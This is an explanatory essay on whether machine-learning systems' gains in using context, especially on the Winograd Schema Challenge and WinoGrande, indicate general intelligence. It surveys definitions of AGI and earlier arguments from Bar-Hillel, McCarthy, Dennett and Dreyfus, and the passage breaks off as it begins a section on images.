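# Is machine-learning systems' progress in recognising context a sign of general intelligence?

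## What do "recognising context" and "general intelligence" mean?

Context is whatever surrounds an item and changes the right response to it, such as the other words in a sentence, the scene around an object, the earlier turns of a conversation, the social situation, or documents supplied with a request. Machine-learning systems, which are programs trained on large collections of examples, have become much better at tasks that depend on context, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or what a request leaves unsaid. Some researchers see this as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Others hold that each gain is specific to certain tasks, and that a system can pass the tests without any general ability. They disagree partly because people use "recognising context" for at least three abilities,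 and because the same system can rank differently under the main definitions of general intelligence.

### Three abilities under one name

The most basic of these abilities is disambiguation, the use of surroundings to identify an item. Willems and Peelen (2021), in *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language*, give the example of a distant object that people see as a boat on a lake but as a car on a road. They also describe degraded pictures of objects that viewers cannot identify in isolation but recognise easily within a scene.

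Pragmatic inference means working out a meaning or a situation that nobody has stated. The remark "sometimes it is better to talk less", another of Willems and Peelen's examples, is general advice in a course on giving presentations but may be a request for silence in a meeting. None of its words are ambiguous, but the listener still has to work out what the speaker wants, which requires some idea of who is present and what they are doing.

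Context learning means taking new knowledge or rules from supplied material and applying them, as when someone reads the rules of an unfamiliar card game and then plays a legal hand. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this ability in models, using material so new or obscure that it is very unlikely to have been in their training data.

Everyday requests mix these abilities. Suppose an employee sends an assistant program the firm's expenses policy, a photograph of a crumpled receipt and the words "is this all right?" The program has to identify the purchase, guess that the employee wants to claim it, and apply rules it has not seen before. These tasks differ considerably in what they require. Boats are on lakes so often that a record of past scenes is nearly enough to identify the distant object, but no past record covers a policy written yesterday. A gain in disambiguation is therefore weak evidence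 about context learning unless the two are found to improve together.

### How a trained model uses context

A trained model computes its output from its input. For a language model, the input is the text so far, and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Earlier words help with that prediction, so training favours parameters that use them, and the model needs no separate component for recognising context.

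A model translating the word "bank" into French has to choose between *banque* (the financial institution) and *rive* (the side of a river). In an invented training text, "bank" appears 10,000 times, 8,000 with the financial meaning and 2,000 with the river meaning, so without any other clue the best prediction gives *banque* a probability of 80%. The word "river" appears near 16 of the financial uses and 200 of the river uses, so when "river" is nearby, *rive* is right in 200 cases out of 216, or 93%. The word "loan" appears near 400 of the financial uses and 2 of the river uses, so when "loan" is nearby, *banque* is right in 400 cases out of 402.

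| Earlier in the passage | Probability of *banque* | Probability of *rive* |
|---|---|---|
| No clue | 80% | 20% |
| "river" | 7% | 93% |
| "loan" | 99.5% | 0.5% |

A neural network that predicts this text well will produce probabilities close to those implied by such counts, even though it does not store the counts themselves. Co-occurrence is therefore enough to get the right answer in this example, so a correct translation is weak evidence of any wider ability.

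Most current language models take relevant words into account through attention, which lets each position in the text draw on other positions. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. When it processes "bank", it computes how well "bank" matches each earlier word and itself, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and forms a weighted sum of the numbers each word contributes. In a toy version, each word contributes two numbers, one for water and one for money. In "The river flooded the bank", suppose "river" contributes (1, 0) with weight 0.6, "flooded" (0.8, 0) with weight 0.2, "bank" itself (0.4, 0.6) with weight 0.15, and the two articles (0, 0) with weight 0.05 together. The sum is 0.82 for water and 0.09 for money. In "The loan pleased the bank", with the same weights, "loan" at (0, 1) and "pleased" at (0, 0), the sum is 0.06 for water and 0.69 for money.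 The later stages of the network therefore receive a different representation of "bank" in each sentence. Real models use far longer lists and repeat the operation many times. Many image models apply it to patches of a picture, so patches showing a lake can influence how the network represents the shape in the middle.

Context learning uses the same mechanism, and the model's parameters stay fixed while it answers. When a model plays a card game from a rule sheet, it uses attention to draw on the sheet at each step. Once the sheet is gone, the model retains nothing about the game, though an outside program can store the rules and supply them again.

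### Four definitions of general intelligence

The term AGI is older than the systems people now apply it to. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would fit any agent at all, whether a person, a dog or a program. Informally, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the formal version an agent and an environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the present situation is, and the agent sends back an action. The agent, π, is a probability for each action conditional on the whole history of the exchange, so use of context is part of the definition from the start. V(π, μ) is the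 total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and it cannot exceed 1. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, which means that simple environments weigh more. One of their small examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Against fair coins the best guess is always one, but a player that keeps count, and changes its guess when the coins look biased, will do well in more versions of the game. Legg and Hutter make the same point about chess. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if somebody changed the rules, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people reworked it. The drawback is practical. No algorithm can compute K for every environment,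 and the formula serves as an ideal more than as a test that anyone could run.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet rejects a single absolute scale and would measure machines against the scope of human intelligence, which is itself limited: people navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors (what it starts with) and its experience into skill at new tasks, taking into account how far those tasks lie from what it has practised. If two systems have the same priors and the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. By this standard, a model that has seen millions of lakes shows little intelligence by recognising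 the boat. A model that plays an unfamiliar game from one page of rules shows more.

Chollet also separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces, a distinction that fits current models poorly. In his example, the training algorithm is the intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is only its product. A finished language model that picks up new games from a page of rules seems to be both. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, raises a different concern about the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which researchers use to apply Chollet's definition. These are sets of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory, and they may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

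Google DeepMind's proposal is a grid. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system by its performance against people and by its generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. Legg is a co-author. Above "No AI" come five levels, which a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists with their thresholds:

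- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso, which the current version of the paper renames Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A general system earns a level only if it reaches the threshold on most cognitive tasks. As of September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots such as ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", with competent performance on short essays and simple coding but not on most other tasks. They also require the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for clarification, both of which bear directly on context. They think breadth without reliability is not enough, and so disagree with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued that the models of mid-2023 were already AGI, partly because those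 models could pick up a task from a few examples in the request. They also caution that failing a list of tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing would show that it is one.

The 2023 grid did not include a standard set of tests. Burnell and colleagues, writing for the same company in March 2026, propose one way to fill that gap. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning and social cognition. They would test each system on tasks it has never seen and compare its results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They illustrate the method with profiles of hypothetical systems. They also find large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. People rely on these four faculties for much of their use of context.

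*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI models against a well-educated adult. An AGI would have to match or exceed such a person in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The ten abilities tested come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from test results. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score. The scores date from October 2025 and cover two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

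| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

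These figures are now old. A copy of the project's website from 19 August 2026 lists only the same two models, so it has no scores for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out later, in September. Other researchers still use the model scores from the original table, as in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The 57% is best read as a measurement of one model from the summer of 2025.

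The table has no separate row for context. GPT-5 has full marks in reading comprehension, which draws heavily on disambiguation. Theory of mind, the attribution of beliefs to other people, is close to pragmatic inference, and its score rose from 0 to the full 2%. GPT-5 did worse on context learning. It scored 0 out of 1% on "adaptation", which requires a system to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and 2 out of 4% on discovering underlying rules.

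The zero for long-term memory storage is the score most relevant to context. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers use very long inputs to compensate for it. Because the model cannot retain what it was given last week, someone has to supply the material again with each request. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that these create a brittle illusion of generality. If they are right, a system may become steadily better at using context partly because it lacks the long-term memory that people have. They also warn against relying on their total score, since a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The total also depends on their choice to weight the abilities equally.

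### Evidence and route

"A sign of general intelligence" can mean that better scores on context-sensitive tasks are evidence that systems have become more general, or that more of the same progress would lead to AGI. The first claim is about the present, and it depends on how likely the scores would be if the systems had no general ability. Scores that a system could reach by co-occurrence alone, as with "bank", are poor evidence. The second claim is a prediction about what would cause AGI, and even good evidence that systems have become more general does not establish it. Similarly, a child's growing vocabulary is a fair indication that the child's mind is developing, but nobody expects learning words alone to produce an adult mind.

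How much the claims differ depends on the definition of intelligence and on the ability in question. Chollet defines intelligence as skill at new tasks gained from little experience, so real gains in context learning would be both evidence of generality and a step towards AGI, while gains in disambiguation might be neither. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, a model could improve on every test that involves supplied material, which would be evidence of greater breadth, and still fall short of AGI because it stored nothing. Progress could also be a step towards AGI without being evidence of generality. Today's scores may owe much to shortcuts, which are regularities in the test data that yield right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure, but work on handling longer inputs and using them better could still supply a part that an AGI needs.

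## Why was context taken as a test of general intelligence, and what happened when machines passed the test?

In the decades after 1950, many researchers believed that a machine would need general intelligence to handle context well. If they were right, a machine's intelligence could be tested with everyday sentences that made sense only to someone who knew about the world. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed such a test in 2010, the Winograd Schema Challenge. By the end of 2019, a language model had scored 90% on it, close to the human result. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had built the test with Levesque, later concluded that the test was flawed.

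### The argument from context to generality

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a remark or a scene means often depends on facts that it leaves out.
2. Nobody can list those facts in advance, because almost any fact could matter to some remark.
3. A machine that handled context in general would therefore need knowledge about as broad as a person's, and a way to find the few relevant facts among everything it knew.
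4. Broad knowledge and a sense of relevance make up much of what people mean by general intelligence.

It follows that a machine that handles context in general is at least close to general intelligence. Turning this into a test also requires the premise that success on a sample of sentences shows that a machine handles context in general.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave an early version of the argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that the pen is a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He was answering Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a program could work out a word's meaning by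 looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, who know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, since the surrounding words do not state those sizes.

He also compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that chooses the writing pen whenever an inkstand is nearby will get only one right. Both sentences contain the same words, so the simple co-occurrence counts that were enough for "bank" cannot tell them apart.

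Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought absurd because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. A machine might be able to make the same inferences, but Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person.

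He himself concluded that translation would go on needing human editors. He conceded that sentences like his might be rare in scientific writing, and that a whole article might contain none. If such sentences are rare, a program can translate most text well without knowing anything about playpens, so a high average score is weak evidence of general intelligence.

### Relevance, the frame problem and AI-complete tasks

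John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a related difficulty in their 1969 paper *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program to reason in formal logic about the results of actions. In one example, a person looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. The program could not prove that the call would go through until they added a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. An action usually leaves almost everything unchanged, and each unchanged fact seemed to need its own statement. With n actions and m changeable facts, a programmer might have to write m × n statements, or 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 facts. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

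Logicians later found compact ways to state that facts persist unless something changes them. Philosophers used the same name for the wider problem of how a reasoner finds the beliefs that matter without going through all of them. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot starts deducing the consequences of pulling out the wagon that holds the battery, and has just proved that this will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. Its designers then build a robot meant to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it does no better, because it has to examine each consequence to find out whether it is irrelevant.

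The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that judging relevance leads to a regress. A fact is relevant only in some context, but a program has to recognise the context from facts it has already picked out as relevant. In Bar-Hillel's sentence, for example, the program must recognise a scene about a child at home to see that the size of a toy box matters. To recognise the scene, it must treat "toy" as an important word, and why that word is important depends on a wider situation still. Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because they are always already in a situation that their bodies, needs and upbringing have made meaningful to them. In his view, a longer list of facts would not give a machine that starting point.

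Both difficulties are most severe for a system that stores knowledge as separate statements and has to search through them. A neural network has no such list to search, so it doesn't check irrelevant facts such as the colour of the walls. Dennett and Dreyfus may therefore have shown only what stops one kind of design from handling context, not that any system able to handle context must be generally intelligent.

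By the late 1980s researchers were using the term "AI-complete", usually credited to Fanya Montalvo, for tasks that supposedly required the whole of intelligence. They often counted full language understanding among them. The term follows "NP-complete" in computer science. A fast method for solving any NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for every problem in a large class, and mathematicians have proved this by showing how to convert one problem into another. Nobody has given a comparable proof for AI-complete tasks. For example, there is no known way to turn a program that resolves pronouns into one that plans a journey. The term is therefore based on a widely shared expectation, which could be wrong for any particular task.

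The same expectation appears in the plans of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion, based on a division of AI into three waves. First-wave systems followed rules that experts had written by hand, and second-wave systems learned statistical patterns from data. Third-wave systems would build models of a situation and adjust as it changed, which DARPA called "contextual adaptation". The scheme thus treated context as something that statistical learning lacked. A year later, a system that clearly belonged to the second wave reached 90% on the best-known test of context in language. That test covers only pronouns, and DARPA meant more than that by context, so the result does not refute the scheme, but it does show that the waves were less distinct than one would expect from their names.

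### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque wanted a replacement for the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) complained that the Turing Test rewards deception. In the Loebner competition, which gave judges five minutes with each contestant, the winning programs relied on jokes, wordplay and changes of subject. Levesque and his colleagues wanted questions that any English-speaking adult would find easy, that a machine could not dodge, and that anyone could mark.

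A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 work on language: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. Levesque and his colleagues called the word that changes the answer the special word. The test presents one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and the program has to identify which of two nouns the pronoun refers to. In the most famous schema, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big in one version and too small in the other. Like Bar-Hillel's sentence, this schema depends on relative size.

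The twin sentences prevent a program from scoring well with simple tricks, such as always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun or always choosing the subject of the sentence. Any rule that ignores the special word gives the same answer to both twins, but the right answer differs between them, so the program will be right half the time. The designers also threw out schemas in which the special word was enough to reveal the answer. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", only the women can be pregnant. In another schema, a racecar passed a school bus because "it was going so fast". "Racecar" and "fast" appear together so often that the designers replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called the remaining schemas "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text should not help much.

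Levesque and colleagues considered the claim that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking "in the full-bodied sense" that we usually reserve for people. They preferred to defend the weaker claim that such a machine is behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. The weaker claim is hard to refute because it is about how we regard people, but for the same reason it leaves open whether a machine that passes has common sense.

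Their paper also contains the objection that critics later made to their own test, but applied to captchas, the distorted numbers that websites ask visitors to read. They rejected captchas as an alternative to the Turing Test because a program trained on an enormous database of distorted digits might do as well as people, and because the task might be too limited to support a general conclusion. They did not think the same could happen with pronouns. They expected a successful system to need explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, though they allowed contestants to use any method.

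#### Scoring the twins

How well the twin design guards against guessing depends on how the test is scored. A program that always picks the first noun gets one sentence right in each pair, so it scores 50% if each sentence counts separately, but zero if it must get both twins right to earn a point. A program that tosses a coin for each sentence averages 50% under the first method and 25% under the second (½ × ½).

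| Strategy | Single sentences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the same noun | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin for each sentence | 50% | 25% |
| Follow word associations, where both special words give the answer away | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows a limit of the design. If "fast" suggests the racecar and "slow" suggests the school bus, a program can get both twins right by association alone. Scoring by pairs catches programs that ignore the special word, but not those that use it as a clue in this way, so the designers had to find such words by eye.

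#### The 2016 contest and the human baseline

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in New York in July 2016. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers' web page (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz), lists four contestants, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) counts six systems. The opening round used 60 pronoun problems taken from books and other published texts, which did not come in twins. The best system got 58% of them right, and the organisers never held the second round. If every problem had offered two choices, random guessing would have done at least as well about one time in eight. Most contestants had built in only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

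People scored 92.1% on the schemas in a 2015 study and 96.5% in a later one. The designers had said that a machine would pass with nearly human accuracy, "presumably close to 100%". In practice, a machine needed a score in the low to mid 90s to match people.

### How language models passed

The first system to beat chance on the full set of 273 test sentences, in 2018, used hand-written rules and web searches, and scored 57.1%. Language models overtook it within months. In the basic method, a program replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn, which gives "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big", and uses the model to calculate which version is more probable. No one has to supply facts about trophies. If the model has learned from its training text the pattern that things that don't fit are big, and that what they don't fit into is small, it will tend to give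 the right version a higher probability.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on examples of one task, raised the score further. Researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on 1,886 easier pronoun problems that 30 students had written, and the score rose to about 72%. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a version that its developers had trained for longer on more text, raised it to 83.1%. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on a new collection of more than 40,000 problems and reached 90.1%.

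| System | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|
| Rules and web searches (2018) | 57.1% |
| Several language models combined, no pronoun training (2018) | 63.8% |
| GPT-2, no pronoun training (2019) | 70.7% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the students' problems (2019) | 72.2% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the students' problems (2019) | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande (2019) | 90.1% |
| People | 92.1% to 96.5% |

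In the last two steps, switching to a better-trained model while keeping the same pronoun problems added 11 points, and giving that model a larger collection of pronoun problems added another 7. So general training on text helped a good deal, but the last 7 points came from practice on the kind of question in the test. Levesque and his fellow designers had never meant to supply training material, since they saw no point in teaching a program to solve Winograd schemas specifically.

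### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi and his colleagues built WinoGrande because they doubted that scores near 90% reflected common sense. Earlier researchers had found that about 13% of the original sentences were open to word association. In one of them a tree falls on a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. WinoGrande was to be much bigger and free of such clues. Its construction went as follows:

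1. Crowd workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of twin sentences. Each writer had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which kept the topics varied.
2. Three other workers checked each sentence. The team kept it only if most of them chose the right answer, agreed that this answer was clearly better, and could not find it from the words next to the pronoun alone. About 53,000 of 77,000 sentences survived.
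3. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of these and discarded them. They used the resulting model to turn each of the other 47,000 sentences into a list of numbers.
4. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of the lists, to predict which option was correct, and tried each classifier on the sentences that it had not seen.
5. They marked the sentences that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time, removed the 500 most predictable, and repeated the process until fewer than 500 qualified.

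This left 12,282 sentences. The rationale for the filter is that such a simple classifier cannot reason about monkeys or suitcases, so if it can predict the answer, the sentence probably contains a regularity that a larger model could exploit too. Some of these regularities are hard for people to notice. In one discarded example, a monkey loves some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting. No single word reveals the answer, but "loves" and "exciting" are both positive, which links "them" to the balls, and enough sentences followed this pattern for a classifier to learn it.

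RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. The human score is based on the majority vote of three workers, so it overstates how well one person does. If the workers made mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 85% of the time for the majority to score 94%.

The gap did not last, and by 2021 another fine-tuned model had reached 91.3%. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples. Kocijan and his colleagues also found that the filter had let clues through. In one sentence that remained, a doctor diagnoses one man as bipolar and another with anxiety, and the task is to say which of them had terrible nerves. By their count, 56% of the filtered sentences had lost their twins, whereas Sakaguchi's team had reported a third.

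WinoGrande showed that a model close to human level on the original sentences fell well short of that level on sentences with fewer clues, but it also supplied the training material with which RoBERTa passed the original test. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that RoBERTa's pass might partly show how many clues the older tests contained. The extra training also raised RoBERTa's score from 86.4% to 90.6% on a test about causes and effects. Pronoun tricks would not obviously explain that improvement, because the test has no pronouns to resolve.

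### Checks for shortcuts and memorised sentences

The most thorough check came from Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*. They retrained the RoBERTa model that had passed the test and scored it by pairs. It got 89.7% of single sentences right (244 out of 272), but got both sentences right in only 79.4% of pairs (108 out of 136), the lowest pair score possible with 28 mistakes. Since it made 28 mistakes and failed 28 pairs, it made exactly one mistake in each failed pair. The two sentences in a pair have opposite answers, so the model must have chosen the same noun in both, even though the special word had changed.

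Elazar's team then removed words from the sentences so that a reader could no longer tell which noun the pronoun referred to. In one version they deleted both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and gave the nouns only as answer choices. In another they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". A model that relied on the situation described in the sentence should have scored no better than chance on these versions.

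| Version of the original sentences | Single sentences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Nouns deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 25% |

The model did better than chance on fragments that make no sense, so the original test does contain shortcuts, but they do not account for most of its score. When the team removed the sentences that earlier researchers had marked as open to word association, the result on pronoun fragments fell to 25.0% of pairs, which is exactly chance. The model still got 79.1% of pairs right on the complete sentences, so it was using something in the relation between the parts of the sentence.

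Elazar and colleagues argue that it had learned this mainly from the tens of thousands of practice problems. To test this, they examined models with no pronoun training. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word, and had the model choose between the two special words, such as "large" and "small" after "the trophy is too". On WinoGrande, every model got fewer than 25% of pairs right, because models often chose the same word whichever noun was in the sentence. The paper's summary says that popular models performed at random, which is true of WinoGrande but too strong for the original test. There, the best model got 57.6% of pairs right, and 54.8% after sentences that could be solved by word association were removed. GPT-4's later score of 87.5% on WinoGrande also counts against the view that such scores require a large set of practice problems, unless the sentences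 were already in GPT-4's training text.

The systems may have seen the answers in training. Levesque claimed the test was Google-proof as long as nobody had posted the answers on the web, but Davis put the schemas online, and articles have cited the trophy sentence hundreds of times. RoBERTa answered both versions of that sentence correctly even when Elazar's team cut it down to a fragment, and the team found some evidence that the model had memorised the sentence. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original test without fine-tuning, but its training text contained some of the questions.

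Memorised answers cannot be the main explanation for the 2019 results, though. WNLI, one version of the test, draws its questions from schemas that the designers had not released, so the models could not have seen those sentences before. RoBERTa models reached 89.0% on it in June 2019, against 96.1% for people. Always giving the more common answer would score about 65% in that format, so the models' margin over guessing is smaller than it looks, but still large.

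Other researchers changed the sentences in ways that should not affect a program's score. For example, the two nouns can be swapped in 131 of the sentences, as when Bob collapses and Carl comes to help him, and a program that follows the situation should change its answer accordingly. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the swap lowered the scores of neural systems but did not affect the rule-based system of 2018. It also reports that models which chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for the choice.

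The checks suggest that RoBERTa had learned more than word association, since it kept most of its score when the associations were gone. They also suggest that the 90% score overstated its reliability, since it failed to account for the one word that mattered in about a fifth of the pairs.

### Did the test fail, or did people move the standard?

Kocijan, Davis and their co-authors say they had relied on two proxy claims, both of which turned out to be false. The claims were that a system able to solve the schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense, and that it would be able to act intelligently in Turing's sense. They trace the error largely to the designers' assumption that a machine would have to work out who feared violence the way people seem to, by using knowledge of permits and protests.

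They also point out that only one of the schemas concerns what one person knows about another's beliefs, and hardly any concern crafts or farming. Even a system that used common sense to solve all of them would have shown it only in the areas they cover. The schemas were also limited to pronouns whose two possible referents both appear in the text. That excludes sentences like "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where "they" refers to people who haven't been mentioned.

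Browning and LeCun (2023) go further in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They argue that disambiguation looked like a test of common sense only to people who believed that understanding a sentence means drawing on a store of knowledge about the world, a view that goes back to early computational theories of the mind. Without that view, they argue, disambiguation tests only competence with language. They conclude that no linguistic test is likely to reveal much about common sense or genuine intelligence.

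Bennett, however, concluded in *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1* that resolving just the sentence about the councilmen takes a rich ontology (an organised inventory of the kinds of things there are), detailed common-sense knowledge and special methods of inference. A 2019 experiment with logical reasoning suggests the same. An algorithm solved 84.2% of the schemas when its author prepared the sentences and the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when a program processed the sentences. Both results show what a logic-based system needs, not what every system needs, and RoBERTa's score is good evidence that some systems can do without these things. Browning and LeCun therefore have the stronger argument on this point.

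Their wider conclusion is less secure because it requires a fairly clean division between knowing a language and knowing about the world, and the trophy sentence is hard to place on either side. It relies on the fact that large things do not fit into small ones, which is a fact about objects even if a model learns it from text. Kocijan and his colleagues point out that the same fact is useful for following a story about packing, planning how to load a van and programming a robot to do it. A model that could use the fact only to resolve pronouns would have a linguistic skill, but if it used the fact reliably in all of these tasks, it would be odd to call the knowledge merely linguistic because the questions came as text. We can therefore learn something about common sense from a written test if it checks whether a model can use the same knowledge in different tasks, which the Winograd schemas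 never did.

An obvious reply to all of these critics is that people called the test weak only after a machine had passed it. This reply has some merit. Levesque and his co-authors described the challenge in 2012 as "far beyond the current state of the art" and offered it as a substitute for the Turing Test. The proposal would have attracted much less interest if they had admitted then that a statistical model might pass without any common sense. If people dismiss every test once a machine passes it, no test can ever disprove the claim that machines lack common sense.

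However, the dates count against the reply as a general charge. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Davis in a letter that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy, a researcher on language processing, said in the same year that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he and his colleagues reached 72.5% in 2019. In 2013 Charles Ortiz was among those who suggested making systems explain their answers, so that they could not pass without reasoning. Trichelair and colleagues published their list of sentences that could be solved by word association in 2018, when the best scores were still around 60%. These critics identified the weakness in advance, and experiments by Elazar's team confirmed part of it.

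The reply is stronger against a different inference, that the systems that passed the test have no common sense because the test was weak. A weak test cannot show that a system lacks common sense. Kocijan and his colleagues support that claim with separate evidence, such as nonsensical answers from GPT-3 and robots with little grasp of their surroundings. That evidence describes systems from 2022 and earlier, and each new generation of models needs to be examined again.

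The failure also leaves most of the original argument intact. Only the added premise, that success on a sample of short sentences shows an ability to handle context in general, proved wrong. Nobody has shown that a machine could handle context in general without broad knowledge and some way of finding what is relevant. A better set of pronoun questions does not look like the remedy either, since Kocijan and his colleagues doubt that any set of many small questions of one kind can test common sense adequately. They suggest larger tasks that are harder to mark, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from instructions. Even so, the old measure is still used in some places. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when "weakly general" AI will arrive includes a Winograd score among its criteria.

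## How well do current systems use context in images, speech and conversation?

Current systems benefit considerably from context, but they often rely on it too much, and they make little use of it when it bears only indirectly on the answer. In images, the setting helps models recognise objects that usually appear there but misleads them about objects that don't. Speech models make good use of a list of likely words but almost no use of a description of the speaker. In conversation, GPT-4 matched people on several tests of hints, irony and false beliefs, though small changes to the test stories had caused an earlier model to fail.

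Most of the evidence comes from tests that, like the Winograd schemas, keep most of a problem fixed and change the part that should matter. For pictures and recordings, researchers usually keep the item and change its surroundings. If the right surroundings raise the score and wrong ones do not, the system is using them. If right, wrong and missing surroundings all give the same score, it is not using them. If the surroundings cause a mistake that the system would not have made on the item alone, they have misled it. A misled system has detected the context but failed to weigh it against the other evidence.

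### Images

An image classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled, and nothing in its training marks which pixels belong to the object. If most photographs of cows also show grass, the classifier will learn to use grass to predict the label "cow". It can then score well on new photographs from the same source, because those also show cows on grass.

Suppose a collection of pictures has equal numbers of cows and seals. Of the cow pictures, 80% show a pasture and 1% a beach. Of the seal pictures, 1% show a pasture and 50% a beach. A new picture contains a blurred animal whose shape is three times as common among cows as among seals. If shape and setting are otherwise unrelated, a classifier that has learned these frequencies multiplies the ratio for shape by the ratio for setting. On a pasture, the odds are 240 to 1 in favour of a cow (3 × 80). On a beach they are 3 to 50, so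 the classifier gives "cow" a probability of only 6%, although the animal looks more like a cow. This is the best possible guess for pictures from that collection, but it becomes a fault when the classifier is used in a place where cows do walk on beaches.

#### Animals in unfamiliar places

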